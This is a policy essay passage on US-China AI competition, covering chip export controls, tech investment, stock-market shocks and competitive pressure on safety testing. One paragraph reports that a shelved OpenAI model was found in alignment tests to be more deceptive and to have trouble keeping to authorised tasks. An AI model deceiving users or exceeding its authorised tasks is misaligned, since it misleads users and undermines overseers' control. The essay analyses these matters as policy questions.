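
The United States tries to make the contest harder for China by restricting its access to chips. In November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

Such controls would help the United States in a war of attrition if they made it too expensive for China to keep competing. But Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. That investment suggests China was not close to giving up. Bessent also defended the American lead as protection against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so his aim was more to stay ahead than to exhaust China.

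The controls have not given the United States as large a lead in models as it has in chips. Chinese chips may be years behind, but the best downloadable Chinese model is about three months behind its American competitors. The gap might have been wider or narrower without the controls. If the controls do slow China down, they give American developers extra time, which the developers can choose to use for testing.

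American companies are also spending heavily to stay in the competition. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could together spend about $740 billion on data centres and other investments in 2026, according to plans Fortune reported that October. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they took in.

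In the war of attrition described earlier, each side pays 5 a year for a prize of 100. If one side's cost rises by 80 percent, to 9, the expected length falls from ten years to about seven, and the up-front test is only just worth its cost. But data centres also earn money, so much of this spending is an investment that the companies hope to recover rather than a pure cost of staying in.

Investors became less sure of that in the autumn. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

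Shocks of this kind could decide which country stays in the competition, since they are hard to foresee and affect one country more than the other. A company short of money might test less so that it can release a product and earn revenue sooner, or it might build more slowly and have more time to test. The fall in share prices doesn't by itself show that any company did either, and it put much less pressure on the American government than on the companies.

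### Companies under two kinds of pressure

Companies build the most advanced systems in both countries, and most of their day-to-day pressure comes from each other. Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading developers change places on performance rankings almost every month. An American company that pauses for a month can therefore lose customers to another American company well before a Chinese model catches up. This makes it hard to attribute an American company's shorter testing to competition with China.

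In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had accepted a delay by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

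OpenAI gave up a planned release even though its competitors were close, which clearly shows that competition doesn't always override caution. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. The choice would have been harder if the model had been useful to customers and dangerous mainly to other people.

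Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Critics cited this in a November statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called the company unsafe. The change fits a pattern Brundage had described the year before, in which the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. These clauses are direct evidence that companies expect their caution to depend on what their competitors do. They apply to competitors in China as well as California, however long the contest lasts.

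Rivalry between states affects AI companies mainly through their own government. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz, who argued in 2025 that the United States would beat China by innovating faster, not by regulating its developers as Europe does. Lobbyists used the same argument to push for a ten-year ban on AI laws in US states. Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race also gives companies a convenient excuse to neglect safety, because they can blame competition with China for skipping tests they would have skipped anyway.

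Military contracts tie companies to this rivalry more directly. The Department of War made deploying new models within 30 days of their public release a main criterion for buying AI. A company that wants those contracts therefore has a commercial reason to meet a deadline that exists because of military rivalry. The company could still test for as long as it liked before the release, so the deadline mostly reduces the time the military has to check how a model behaves in military use.

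In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slower development. Within weeks, subscribers to their chatbots sued four companies, claiming that this support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

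Competition law is an obstacle to agreements between companies, but not to agreements between states. Congress could exempt American companies so that they could agree on a slower pace, but they would still face Chinese developers about three months behind them. The exemption wouldn't bind those developers or let anyone inspect their work.
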